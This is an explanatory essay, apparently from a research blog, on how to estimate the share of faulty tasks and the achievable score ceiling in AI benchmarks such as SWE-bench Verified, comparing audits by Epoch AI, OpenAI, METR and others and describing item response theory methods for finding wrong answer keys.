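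The division also assumes that all 47 human patches were good, and that maintainers accept good patches equally often whoever wrote them. The second assumption may be wrong, even though METR hid who wrote each patch. The human patches are already in the projects' code, so a maintainer could recognise one, and AI-written code often has a distinctive style.

Suppose half of each of two models' patches are good, but the maintainers accept 68 percent of the first model's good patches and only 58 percent of the second's because they dislike the second model's style. The raw scores are then 34 and 29 percent. Dividing both by 0.68 raises them to 50 and about 43 percent, which widens the gap from 5 points to about 7, even though both models produce the same share of good patches.

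Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with AI graders. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

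#### How uncertain the baseline is

The 68 percent baseline comes from 47 reviews. Its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47), or 6.8 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 55 to 81 percent. The ceiling is probably below 80 percent, but the sample is too small to be certain.

METR divides every model's raw score by the same baseline, but its error bars leave out the uncertainty in that baseline. A raw score of 34 percent becomes 62 percent with a baseline of 55 percent, and 42 percent with a baseline of 81 percent. Averaging over models does not shrink an error in the baseline, because the same error affects every score.

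METR's main result still holds. After the division, the maintainers' scores are on average 24.2 points below the automatic grader's, with a standard error of 2.7. By rough arithmetic from METR's averages, the gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55 percent and about 30 points with a baseline of 81 percent.

The choice of baseline also affects how fast the models seem to improve. In the raw figures, the maintainers' scores rose 15.5 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. After the division, the difference was 9.6 points a year. The low ceiling accounts for more than a third of the apparent lag, because the maintainers' raw scores show only 68 percent of each improvement. METR considers the evidence for even the remaining lag weak. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the lag fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

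### Random disagreement and permanently wrong tasks

A 68 percent acceptance rate could arise in two ways. Every human patch might have a 68 percent chance of acceptance at each review, depending on the reviewer and the day, or 68 percent of the patches might pass every review while the rest fail every one. Distinguishing between these cases requires several reviews of each patch.

Suppose several independent maintainers review each patch and the majority decides. The table gives the expected acceptance rate if the disagreement is purely random, if it is permanent, and in a mixed case where 20 percent of patches always fail and the rest have an 85 percent chance of passing each review.

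| Reviewers per patch | Purely random | Mixed | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 78% | 68% |
| 9 | 87% | 80% | 68% |

With enough reviewers, the random case approaches 100 percent, while the mixed case stops at 80 percent. With only three reviewers, the two cases would give nearly the same result. The gain comes from the majority vote. Averaging the individual decisions would make the 68 percent figure more precise but would not raise it.

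METR takes the high progress ratings as a sign that personal judgement plays a part in the final decision. That is plausible, but a permanent cause could produce the same ratings. For example, if a project has tightened its rules since it merged a patch, every current maintainer might reject the patch over the same small detail.

A high rejection rate can also come from a strict reviewer rather than bad patches. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes statistical models, the first from 1979, that estimate the correct labels and each reviewer's reliability together. These models need several people to judge the same items, but in METR's study, Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, and scikit-learn's two maintainers reviewed different patches.

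Extra reviews do not have to cover every patch. *Get Another Label?*, by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, examines when it helps to have several imperfect people label the same data, and finds that relabeling carefully chosen items is generally better than relabeling all of them. For METR, the obvious place to start would be the 15 human patches that the maintainers rejected.

SWE-bench's grader is a program, so repeated grading would fix few of its errors. A second run may help if an unstable environment makes the grader give different results for the same patch. But the test for pylint-4551 will reject a patch without "get_annotation" every time. Only someone who reads both the issue and the test can find out that the rejected patch was correct.

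## Estimating the share of faulty tasks by audit

Researchers can estimate the share of faulty tasks in a benchmark by auditing a sample. Reviewers read each sampled task's prompt alongside its tests or answer key and decide whether a correct solution could fail. They then use the share of faulty tasks in the sample to estimate the share in the whole benchmark.

Epoch AI's June 2025 audit of SWE-benchVerified estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent. OpenAI's February 2026 audit implies a rate of about 16 percent, which would put the highest achievable score only a few points above the best scores at the time.

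### Choosing which tasks to read

The audit pool is the set of tasks that reviewers read. Auditors could draw it at random, but Epoch AI and OpenAI both chose tasks that strong models fail. This works for estimating the ceiling because tasks that models pass repeatedly are unlikely to be unsolvable, and reading them would tell reviewers little about it.

Suppose 82 of 500 tasks are unsolvable, and a strong model fails all of them plus 56 sound tasks. Reviewers who read those 138 failed tasks can find all 82. If they read 138 random tasks instead, they would find only about 23. Their estimate of the unsolvable share of the benchmark would then have a 95 percent interval from about 11 to 22 percent, too wide to show whether the ceiling on scores is above or below 80 percent.

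Failed tasks are a poor place to look for lenient tests, because models tend to pass tasks that have them. An auditor has to examine patches that passed instead. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often faulty patches pass the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents. Of 1,854 different patches that had passed, the researchers could show by running the code that 26.1 percent had broken something that worked before. Such patches were common on both easy and hard tasks.

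An audit of only failed tasks also misses faulty tasks that models pass. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models read the issue and tests for every task in SWE-bench Verified to find tests that require a detail the issue doesn't specify. Both models flagged 5 percent of the tasks that at least nine in ten leading submissions solve. In one, the tests required a list in a particular order that the issue didn't state. Most agents happened to choose that order, so the fault lowered the pass rate only slightly. But an audit of failed tasks also misses unsolvable tasks that models pass only because they have seen the developers' fix.

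### Judging each task

Reviewers need a common standard before they start. For the 2024 screening that produced SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's engineers first rated 50 tasks carefully, then used them to test applicants. Only developers who passed could take part.

Several people should read each task independently, because one reader can easily miss a fault. The auditor also needs a rule for combining their verdicts, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result. Suppose 50 of 500 tasks are faulty, and three reviewers each catch 70 percent of the faulty tasks and wrongly flag 5 percent of the sound ones, with independent errors. On average, the audit would count about 113 tasks as faulty if one flag is enough, 42 if two are required, and 17 if all three are required.

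| A task counts as faulty if | Faulty tasks caught | Sound tasks wrongly flagged | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| any reviewer flags it | 97% | 14% | 113 |
| at least two flag it | 78% | 0.7% | 42 |
| all three flag it | 34% | 0.01% | 17 |

OpenAI used the first rule in 2024, when one severe rating was enough to remove a task. That makes sense for building a benchmark, where losing some sound tasks is acceptable, but it would greatly overstate an error rate. In the 2026 audit, OpenAI had a second team check every problem that one of its engineers flagged.

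Real reviewers also share blind spots. If none of them knows a project well, they may all object to a requirement that any regular contributor would expect. Reviewers who know that the best models failed every task under review may also go looking for faults.

Auditors can measure such bias by including tasks that are almost certainly sound. Aggarwal and Hu tested their two models on 94 tasks that the 2024 annotators had rated fine and that nearly all leading submissions solve, with patches that differ from one another. One model flagged 18 percent of these tasks. When the researchers required both models to agree, the figure fell to 4 percent, while the share of known faulty tasks they caught fell only from 94 to 89 percent. (The other model did just as well alone as the pair did together.)

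Running code can settle many disagreements about whether a test is unfair. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django task in which a date field crashes if a request contains an enormous year. The issue says only that the field should not crash, but the test requires the exact output "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. Anyone who doubts that the test is too strict can check by writing such a fix and running the test on it.

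Zhang and colleagues did this throughout SWE-Gym, using two families of language models as auditors. They counted a task as faulty only if its tests rejected an alternative fix that followed the issue. The two families reviewed and debated each other's fixes on 374 tasks, mostly because their ratings disagreed or were uncertain, and cleared 171 of those tasks. Deciding whether an alternative fix is a reasonable reading of the issue still takes judgement, and 128 of the 1,091 final verdicts had the support of only one family.

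### Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10 percent

Brand and Denain looked at the top five submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard and identified 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They inspected 40 of these by hand, looking for unclear issues and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 to be invalid. That is 35 percent of the tasks they inspected. To scale this up to the whole benchmark, one multiplies it by the pool's share of all tasks:

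share faulty = (85 / 500) × (14 / 40) = 6.0%

This calculation assumes that every task outside the pool is sound. To allow for faults elsewhere, Brand and Denain applied the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved, which raised the estimated share of faulty tasks to 10 percent. The increase implies that there were about 60 tasks in this group.

The extension probably overstates the share of faulty tasks, since tasks that more systems solve are less often faulty. In Zhang and colleagues' main sample from SWE-Gym, 74 percent of the tasks that their model never solved had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. A faulty task that one of the five submissions solved also lowers a fully able model's score less than a task that nobody can pass does.

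With only 40 inspected tasks, the 35 percent is itself uncertain. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100 percent even when the count is very low. For a share p in a sample of n tasks, it is

interval = ( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 14 of 40, the interval runs from about 22 to 50 percent. The 6 percent estimate could then be anywhere from 4 to 9 percent, and the 10 percent estimate anywhere from 6 to 14.

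The formula assumes that the 40 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool. But the 40 were almost half of the 85 tasks, so the true range is somewhat narrower, roughly 24 to 46 percent. Brand and Denain do not say how they chose the 40. If they started with the tasks that looked most suspicious, the other 45 probably contain fewer faults.

Brand and Denain judged the tasks harshly because they wanted an upper bound on the error rate. For example, one issue mentions that negative hours cause a failure, but the tests also check negative minutes. They counted this task as faulty, although many programmers would have fixed both. They thought a looser standard could bring the error rate closer to 5 percent.

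### OpenAI's estimate of 16 percent

OpenAI ran a single model, o3, on the benchmark 64 times and audited the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task.

OpenAI reports that 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, which comes to 82 tasks. If every task outside the pool is sound, then

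share faulty = 82 / 500 = 16.4%

and the ceiling is 83.6 percent if no model can pass any of the 82.

OpenAI's engineers reviewed every task in the pool, so this estimate has no sampling error. Its main weakness is that the engineers may have misjudged some tasks. If 10 of the 82 tasks were sound, the ceiling would be 85.6 percent. If the engineers missed 10 unsolvable tasks among the other 56, it would be 81.6 percent.

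The assumption that nobody can pass any of the faulty tasks is also too strong. OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some in a few of its 64 runs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, though OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination.

The two audits lead to different readings of the best score at the time, Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9 percent. If the ceiling is 83.6 percent, the model failed only about 3 percent of the sound tasks. By Epoch AI's figures, it failed between 10 and 14 percent.

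### Why the two estimates differ

OpenAI read a larger pool of tasks and found a higher share of them faulty. The table separates the two effects by combining each pool with each rate.

| | 35% faulty (Epoch AI's rate) | 59.4% faulty (OpenAI's rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 tasks (Epoch AI's pool) | 30 tasks, 6.0% of the benchmark | 50 tasks, 10.1% |
| 138 tasks (OpenAI's pool) | 48 tasks, 9.7% | 82 tasks, 16.4% |

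The larger pool accounts for between a third and three-fifths of the difference, depending on which effect you apply first. Epoch AI's 10 percent estimate already corrects for this, because it covers about 143 tasks. The rest is mostly the difference between 35 and 59.4 percent.

Chance is unlikely to explain that difference. If 59.4 percent of Epoch AI's pool had been faulty, a random sample of 40 tasks would have contained about 24 faulty ones on average. The probability of finding only 14 would have been well under one percent.

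The make-up of the pools should have had the opposite effect, since tasks that no system solved are presumably more likely to be faulty. Epoch AI's pool contained only tasks that five systems had all failed, whereas OpenAI's also included tasks that o3 sometimes solved.

Brand and Denain's harsh standard should also have raised their figure. OpenAI may have been harsher still, but under its stated test a task counted as faulty only if it was extremely hard or impossible even for the most capable person or model.

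The estimates most likely differ because of the effort that went into each review. A test that calls a function by name can look reasonable until someone tries to solve the task without knowing that name. If Brand and Denain caught about six in ten of the faults in their sample, they would have found a rate of 35 percent when the true rate was 59 percent. Six independent readers miss far fewer faults but raise more false alarms. OpenAI does not say how many flags its second team rejected, or whether the engineers also reviewed any tasks that o3 always solved.

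Aggarwal and Hu's results support the higher rate. Their two models flagged 85 percent of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved. The models' input included only the issue and the tests, not agents' results, so those results did not influence which tasks they flagged. Epoch AI's SWE-bench page still gave the estimate of 5 to 10 percent in May 2026, three months after OpenAI published its audit.

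### METR's check of rejected patches

As part of its study of whether maintainers would accept AI-written patches, METR showed them 31 patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 tasks. The maintainers considered a rejected patch valid on only one of the 27 tasks, or 3.7 percent, with a Wilson interval of about 1 to 18 percent.

METR's figure is consistent with OpenAI's 59.4 percent because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted only tasks whose tests had rejected one. An unfair test may do no harm in a particular case because the patch it rejects is wrong for some other reason.

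Faulty tasks also make up a smaller share of a weaker model's failures, because it fails more of the sound tasks. Suppose a model scores 60 percent and fails all 82 of the tasks that OpenAI found faulty. Those tasks are then 41 percent of its 200 failures. If half of its patches for those tasks are correct, about 20 percent of the patches that the tests reject are correct.

Maintainers would not accept all of those patches either. If they accepted 68 percent, as they did with human patches, they would approve about 14 percent of the model's failed patches, which is within METR's interval. The figure would be lower if maintainers accept AI-written patches less often than human ones, as METR's main results suggest.

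METR's sample was also small and unrepresentative. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR did not select them at random. None came from Django, which supplies nearly half of all the tasks. But the maintainers knew their own code better than most outside reviewers would, so they may have recognised a requirement as normal for their project when an outsider would have called it hidden.

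Aggarwal and Hu's second experiment suggests that wrong rejections are much more common among the leading agents. A language model loosened the tests of the flagged tasks to accept other reasonable fixes. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions, choosing patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. With the looser tests, 61 percent passed. By rough arithmetic, the patches that passed make up about a third of all the failures of these 30 submissions.

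That third is an upper bound, because a looser test also lets some wrong patches through. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen the tests of tasks neither judge had flagged, and 29 percent of the failed patches then passed. In most of the control cases they checked, the patch fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related one.

### Never-solved tasks on other benchmarks

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 models on 23,250 questions about images, taken from 18 existing benchmarks. Manual checks showed that 27.8 percent of the 695 questions that no model answered correctly were faulty. These questions had a wrong answer in the key, were ambiguous, or had a grader that could not recognise a correct answer.

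| Benchmark and source | What models failed to do | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Brand and Denain) | None of five leading submissions solved the task | 35% of 40 inspected |
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | o3 did not solve it consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of 138 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Aggarwal and Hu) | None of 30 leading submissions solved it | 85% |
| SWE-Gym (Zhang and colleagues) | A small model failed it in all eight attempts | 74% of 77 |
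| 18 image benchmarks (Yuan and colleagues) | None of 12 models answered it correctly | 27.8% of 695 |

The range is too wide to assume that a fixed share of never-solved tasks is faulty. The share depends partly on how many sound tasks are too hard for the models, because more of these tasks in the pool means a smaller faulty share. Some of the image benchmarks, such as ZeroBench, contain sound questions that are very difficult for current models.

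The share of never-solved tasks that are faulty also depends on how common faults are in the whole benchmark. SWE-Gym never went through a human screening like that of SWE-bench Verified, and Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 55 percent of the tasks they judged. That helps explain why most of the never-solved tasks were faulty even though the model was small and must have found many sound tasks too hard. The 74 percent does not depend entirely on the language models' verdicts, because the contrast was similar when Zhang and colleagues used labels that human annotators had given the same tasks in an earlier study. By those labels, 61 percent of the never-solved tasks were faulty, compared with 21 percent of the sometimes-solved ones.

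The image benchmarks also show that auditing only never-solved questions can miss many faults. The 27.8 percent of never-solved questions found faulty amounts to about 193 questions, or less than 1 percent of the total. Yuan and colleagues later searched a wider pool of 8,831 questions, which excluded those that models could answer without the image and those that almost every model got right. They confirmed 1,569 faulty questions in this pool, about eight times as many as among the never-solved ones.

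If a multiple-choice question has a wrong answer key, some of the 12 models will probably pick the option marked correct by mistake, and the question will then count as solved. A coding agent is much less likely to guess the name of a function that the prompt doesn't mention. The pool of never-solved tasks therefore contains a larger share of the faulty tasks on a coding benchmark than on a multiple-choice one.

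### Whether more than 20 percent of the tasks could be faulty

p.b. dismissed an error rate above 20 percent as far too high, and older studies of benchmarks seem to support that view. A 2021 study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, which Yuan and colleagues cite, put the average rate of label errors across ten major benchmarks at 3.3 percent. They also cite a later re-examination of MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, as evidence that even a small error rate can change how models rank.

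These older rates are a poor guide to coding benchmarks because they include only errors in the answer key. A coding task can also be faulty because its tests require a detail that the description leaves out.

Recent audits of coding benchmarks have found far higher rates:

- **SWE-Gym.** The 55 percent that Zhang and colleagues found includes only tests that reject correct fixes, and leaves out lenient tests.
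- **SWE-bench Pro.** Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35 percent of its 731 public tasks.
- **The revision of SWE-bench Pro.** *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes repairs to, or the removal of, 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66 percent. Some of these had tests that were too weak, so the figure overstates the effect on the ceiling.

Rates above 20 percent are therefore common in benchmarks of this kind. The 2024 screening should have lowered the rate in SWE-bench Verified, but may not have brought it below 20 percent.

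Aggarwal and Hu estimate that more than 20 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. Their model judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 20 to 27. That interval does not account for the judges' mistakes, but the earlier formula for an imperfect grader can correct for them. The judges caught 89 percent of faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 4 percent of sound ones when tested, which gives a corrected estimate of about 22.5 percent. The 4 percent comes from only 94 tasks, however, and the true rate could be as high as 10 percent, which would lower the estimate to about 17 percent. The rate of wrong flags may be higher still on borderline tasks, because the 94 were clear cases.

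A share of 23 percent would still not put the ceiling below 80, because agents pass many of the flagged tasks. The top 30 submissions solved 31 percent of them on average. A model that did equally well on the flagged tasks and solved all the others would score

0.766 + 0.234 × 0.31 = 83.9%

This estimate is almost the same as the 83.6 percent ceiling from OpenAI's audit. OpenAI's ceiling is based on the assumption that models pass none of a smaller set of faulty tasks, while this one is based on the assumption that they pass almost a third of a larger set. If some of those passes came from memory, the true ceiling would be lower.

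The same results show how much of the shortfall was due to the models. The top 30 submissions solved 88 percent of the tasks that the judges did not flag. By rough arithmetic, the average submission lost about 16 points on flagged tasks and 9 points on the rest. Faulty tests can't account for all 16 points, since flagged tasks are also harder in other ways, and some of the 9 points may come from faults that the judges missed. Even so, these submissions had sound tasks left to solve.

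p.b. was probably right that fewer than 20 percent of the tasks are impossible to pass, but the margin was much smaller than the estimate of 5 to 10 percent suggested. With a ceiling of 83.6 percent, a model that failed just one in twenty of the sound tasks would score slightly under 80.

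## Finding faulty tasks from models' answers

For its 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers read each of 138 tasks. Another method takes much less work and needs only a table of which model passed which task. Stronger models should pass a hard but sound task more often than weaker ones. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models won't pass the task more often, and may even pass it less often.

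Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flagged a faulty problem this way in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Sasha scores 14 points in a basketball game and Julie scores 4 fewer. In the next game, Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie did in the first. The question asks for Sasha's total. Julie scored 10, so Sasha scored 4 in the second game and 18 altogether. The key gives 14, so the benchmark marks the correct answer wrong and accepts Sasha's score from the first game alone.

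### Two tasks and ten models

Suppose ten models attempt two tasks. Model 1 is the weakest and model 10 the strongest, and a tick marks a pass.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Task B | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Three of the ten models pass task A and three pass task B, so the pass rate doesn't distinguish the two tasks. But the models that pass task A are strong, as one would expect if the task is hard and sound. The models that pass task B are weak, which suggests that its answer key contains a mistake that weak models also make.

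A simple way to measure this is to correlate models' results on each task with their total scores. The correlation is positive for task A and negative for task B. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that the correlation must be positive for every task if a model's total score captures everything the benchmark measures about its ability. A negative correlation therefore suggests a fault but doesn't prove one. The task may need a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't test, and the models with high totals may be worse at it.

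Truong and colleagues used a similar measure, the correlation between pairs of questions, to pick the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks. Experts then read them. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 were faulty. One GSM8K question asked for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The correct answer was $7, but the grader rejected "$7.00". The question and the answer key were both correct, so a reviewer who looked only at those would have missed the fault.

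Truong and colleagues tried three such measures on GSM8K, where an earlier study had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Each measure flagged a different set of questions, and none found all 88.

### The four-parameter model

A correlation can show that a task looks suspicious, but not how often a very strong model would pass it. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, can in principle estimate that. It fits a curve to each task that gives the chance of a pass at every level of ability. The version with four parameters per task is

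P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1. The symbols have the following meanings:

- P is the chance that a particular model passes a particular task.
- θ is the model's ability, on a scale with no upper end. Researchers usually set the average of the models they tested to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.
- b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals b has a chance halfway between c and d.
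- a is the task's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance changes with ability.
- c is the lower limit, the chance that a very weak model passes. It is about 0.25 if models guess among four options, and close to 0 if they have to write working code.
- d is the upper limit, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model passes.

On a coding task with a = 2, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 0.5, models of ability 1, 2 and 3 pass 25, 44 and 49 percent of the time. No model, however able, passes more than 50 percent of the time. If d were 1, the same models would pass 50, 88 and 98 percent of the time.

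The ceiling of a benchmark is the average of d over its N tasks:

ceiling = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

This is the earlier formula for the ceiling, with a separate value for each task instead of one average for all the faulty ones.

Many studies use simpler versions of the model that fix d at 1. Those versions assume that a good enough AI system will pass every task, so they can't reveal an unsolvable one.

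In *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) applied item response theory to leaderboard data for 161 systems and 11,873 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark. Their model included an upper limit, d, on the chance of a correct answer to each question. They called this limit feasibility and took 1 − d as a measure of annotation errors that make questions unsolvable. One question with low feasibility asks for two examples of types of Turing machine. The answer key leaves out five types, and the grader accepts only a single unbroken piece of the text, so a system can't name two types that appear in different places.

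Rodriguez and colleagues also read 60 questions by hand. Errors were much more common among questions that weak systems passed more often than strong ones. But they chose the 60 by difficulty, discrimination and how badly the model predicted the results, so they did not test whether low feasibility is a reliable sign of a fault. The three people who judged the questions agreed with one another only modestly.

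### Land and Bikel's search for wrong labels

Land and Bikel applied the four-parameter model to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of maths and science. In the other four, an AI model picks the best of two or four answers to a request, and the answer key records which one the benchmark's creators consider best. The researchers tested 114 AI models from 2023 to 2026, leaving out any whose results were too similar to another's. Six were reward models, which score answers instead of writing them.

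They first removed 1,685 questions on which every model except the reward models gave the same answer, and 137 on which the most common answer was tied or invalid. They then fitted the remaining 19,164 in two stages.

In the first stage, Land and Bikel estimated each model's ability. Wrong labels would distort this estimate by penalising the models that answer correctly. They therefore used only the 16,300 questions whose results correlated above 0.2 with the models' results on similar questions, and fixed d at 1 for all of them. In the second stage, they kept the abilities fixed and fitted a separate curve to each question.

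The estimates of d were too crude to identify faulty questions by simply listing those with the lowest values. About two-thirds of the questions had a d above 0.999, and 151 had a d below 0.001, which left little basis for ranking questions within either group. The fit also sometimes settled on the wrong curve. One question with a wrong label got a d of 0.73, although stronger models chose the labelled answer less often than weaker ones.

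Land and Bikel therefore fitted a curve to the results for each question twice more, once with d forced to 1, so that the curve can't fall as ability increases, and once with d forced to 0, so that it can't rise. The better explanation is the curve that makes the actual results more probable.

The table applies this to the two invented tasks, assuming the ten models' abilities are evenly spaced. Each percentage is the probability of exactly the observed passes and failures under the best-fitting curve of that kind.

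| | Best curve with d = 1 | Best curve with d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 8% | 0.2% |
| Task B | 0.2% | 11% |

For task B, the best falling curve gives the four weakest models a 75 percent chance each and the others almost none. The best curve with d = 1 is flat and gives all ten models a 30 percent chance each. The falling curve makes the results almost 50 times as probable as the flat one does.

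The researchers calculate a score by taking the logarithm of this ratio and dividing the result by the number of models. The score is about 0.39 for task B and −0.36 for task A. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better. Of the 19,164 questions, 874 had positive scores.

To see how many of these really had wrong labels, Land and Bikel compared several ways of ranking the questions. The table shows the share of wrong labels among the top-ranked questions, excluding questions where the best answer is a matter of taste.

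| Questions ranked by | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced d = 0 against forced d = 1 | 98% | 95% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with the models' other results | 98% | 88% |
| Lowest fitted d | 95% | 87% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80% | 73.5% |

Counting how many models disagree with the answer key works worst when all models are included, because it doesn't separate hard questions from mislabelled ones. Counting disagreements among only the ten strongest models works almost as well as the full method, so maintainers could get most of the benefit without fitting any curves.

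The 95 percent figure depends on labels that GPT-5.4 set. The researchers gave it the arguments of up to three strong models on each side and had it decide whether the key was right. If strong models make the same mistake, they will disagree with a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may label the key wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 barely changed the ranking, but the other models could still share its mistakes.

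Land and Bikel also read the highest-scoring questions themselves. They found that GPT-5.4 correctly identified many of the errors, though it sometimes accepted the answer key when both answers were defensible. They recommend using the scores to decide which questions people should review, not to correct labels automatically.

### Tasks that every model fails

The method can't distinguish a broken task from one that is still too hard if every model fails both and guessing doesn't help. Suppose the ten models all fail two more tasks, C and D. Task C is sound, but so hard that the strongest model has a 2 percent chance of passing and the others have less. The chance that all ten fail it is about 97 percent. Task D is impossible, so they always fail it. The results are the same for both tasks, although d is 1 for C and 0 for D.

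Tasks that no model has solved matter most for explaining a plateau. In Brand and Denain's audit of SWE-bench Verified, there were 85 tasks out of 500 that none of the five leading submissions had solved. Even if d were 1 for the other 415, the ceiling could be anywhere from 83 to 100 percent, depending on how many of the 85 are solvable. If a stronger model passed some of them, that would show they are solvable, but the plateau would then already be ending.

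Researchers who fit these models treat such tasks differently. Land and Bikel left them out of the fit. In Rodriguez and colleagues' model, a task that most systems fail tends to get a low feasibility. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used a model without an upper limit, which in effect gives every task that no system has solved the same maximum difficulty. The same failures can therefore count as evidence of a broken task or of a very hard one, depending on the statistical model.

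This makes the results in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues used a neural network to fit the four-parameter model to 12 language models' answers to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Feasibility was low on two science benchmarks, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, and they took this as a sign of badly designed questions.

But the three benchmarks with the lowest average feasibility (the third is Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge) also have the highest average difficulty. Across all 11 benchmarks, the rank correlation between difficulty and low feasibility is about 0.95. Some of these questions may be badly designed, but the 12 models, which included four deliberately weak ones, may also not have been good enough to answer them.

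Land and Bikel's results for GPQA Diamond support the second explanation. They used a larger panel that included much newer models, and only 6 of their 165 questions had a positive score. The two studies measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of these questions have a correct answer key and were hard for the earlier models.

#### Why guessing helps

A task that every model fails is more informative if models can pass by guessing. On a two-option question with a correct answer key, a model that guesses at random passes half the time. The chance that ten models guessing independently all fail is 1 in 1,024, and with a hundred models it is practically zero. If they all choose the option marked wrong, something other than chance must explain it, and an error in the key is an obvious candidate.

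Land and Bikel read the 27 questions on which all the models except the reward models disagreed with the key. They judged that 22 had wrong labels and the other 5 were matters of taste, so none was simply too hard. One question asked for a Java program, and the key rated a one-sentence description of a method above a working program. On Yuan and colleagues' image benchmarks, by contrast, most of the questions that no model answered correctly were sound.

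Models can't pass SWE-bench tasks by guessing, so a row of failures there can't show that they are doing worse than chance. Comparing d = 1 with d = 0 would probably also miss many tasks with over-strict tests. Suppose models sometimes pass such a task by choosing the expected function name by chance, and strong models do so no more often than weak ones. A level curve then fits well, and both d = 1 and d = 0 can produce one, so the score is close to zero. Wrong answer keys are easier to detect because strong models avoid the answer that the key marks as correct. Land and Bikel did not test any benchmark in which models write code and hidden tests grade it.

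### Shared mistakes, small panels and contamination

Models from different developers are often trained on similar data and can make the same mistakes. If weak models guess at random on a hard question while strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the pass rate falls as ability rises, as it does when the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel think this explains the six GPQA Diamond questions with positive scores. They treated all of GPQA's keys as correct, because experts wrote and checked the questions and non-experts can't easily judge them.

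Shared mistakes also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. The statistical model treats results as independent after accounting for each system's ability and the task's properties. If 30 leaderboard submissions all use the same few language models, they provide much less evidence than 30 unrelated systems would.

The method also becomes less accurate with fewer models. Among the 100 questions with the highest scores, the share with wrong labels fell from 98 percent with all 114 models to 90 percent with 29 models and 71 percent with 7. Truong and colleagues recommend testing 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The method requires every model's result on every task, and often only a benchmark's organisers have that data.

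Contamination can hide a fault. Suppose older models fail a task because its tests require a function name that isn't in the prompt, while newer models pass because they saw the developers' fix in training. If the newer models are also stronger, the pass rate rises with ability and the task looks hard but sound. The fitted d is then too high, and so is the estimated ceiling. Contamination could also explain why one reward model in Land and Bikel's panel agreed with wrong labels far more often than the others did.

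### Ability that rises while the score is flat

Item response theory can also reveal progress that a raw score doesn't show. Hofmann and colleagues studied models during training, when developers test them repeatedly to see whether they are still improving. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of each question from the results of 102 other models. Then they tested each model in training on questions chosen to match its ability, and estimated that ability from its answers.

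The choice of questions matters because very easy and very hard ones add little information. In this model, the information that a question provides about a model's ability is

I = a² × p(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. With the same discrimination, a question that the model has a 50 percent chance of getting right is about 13 times as informative as one that it has a 98 percent chance of getting right. The procedure therefore starts with one question and keeps choosing the most informative one left, based on the answers so far.

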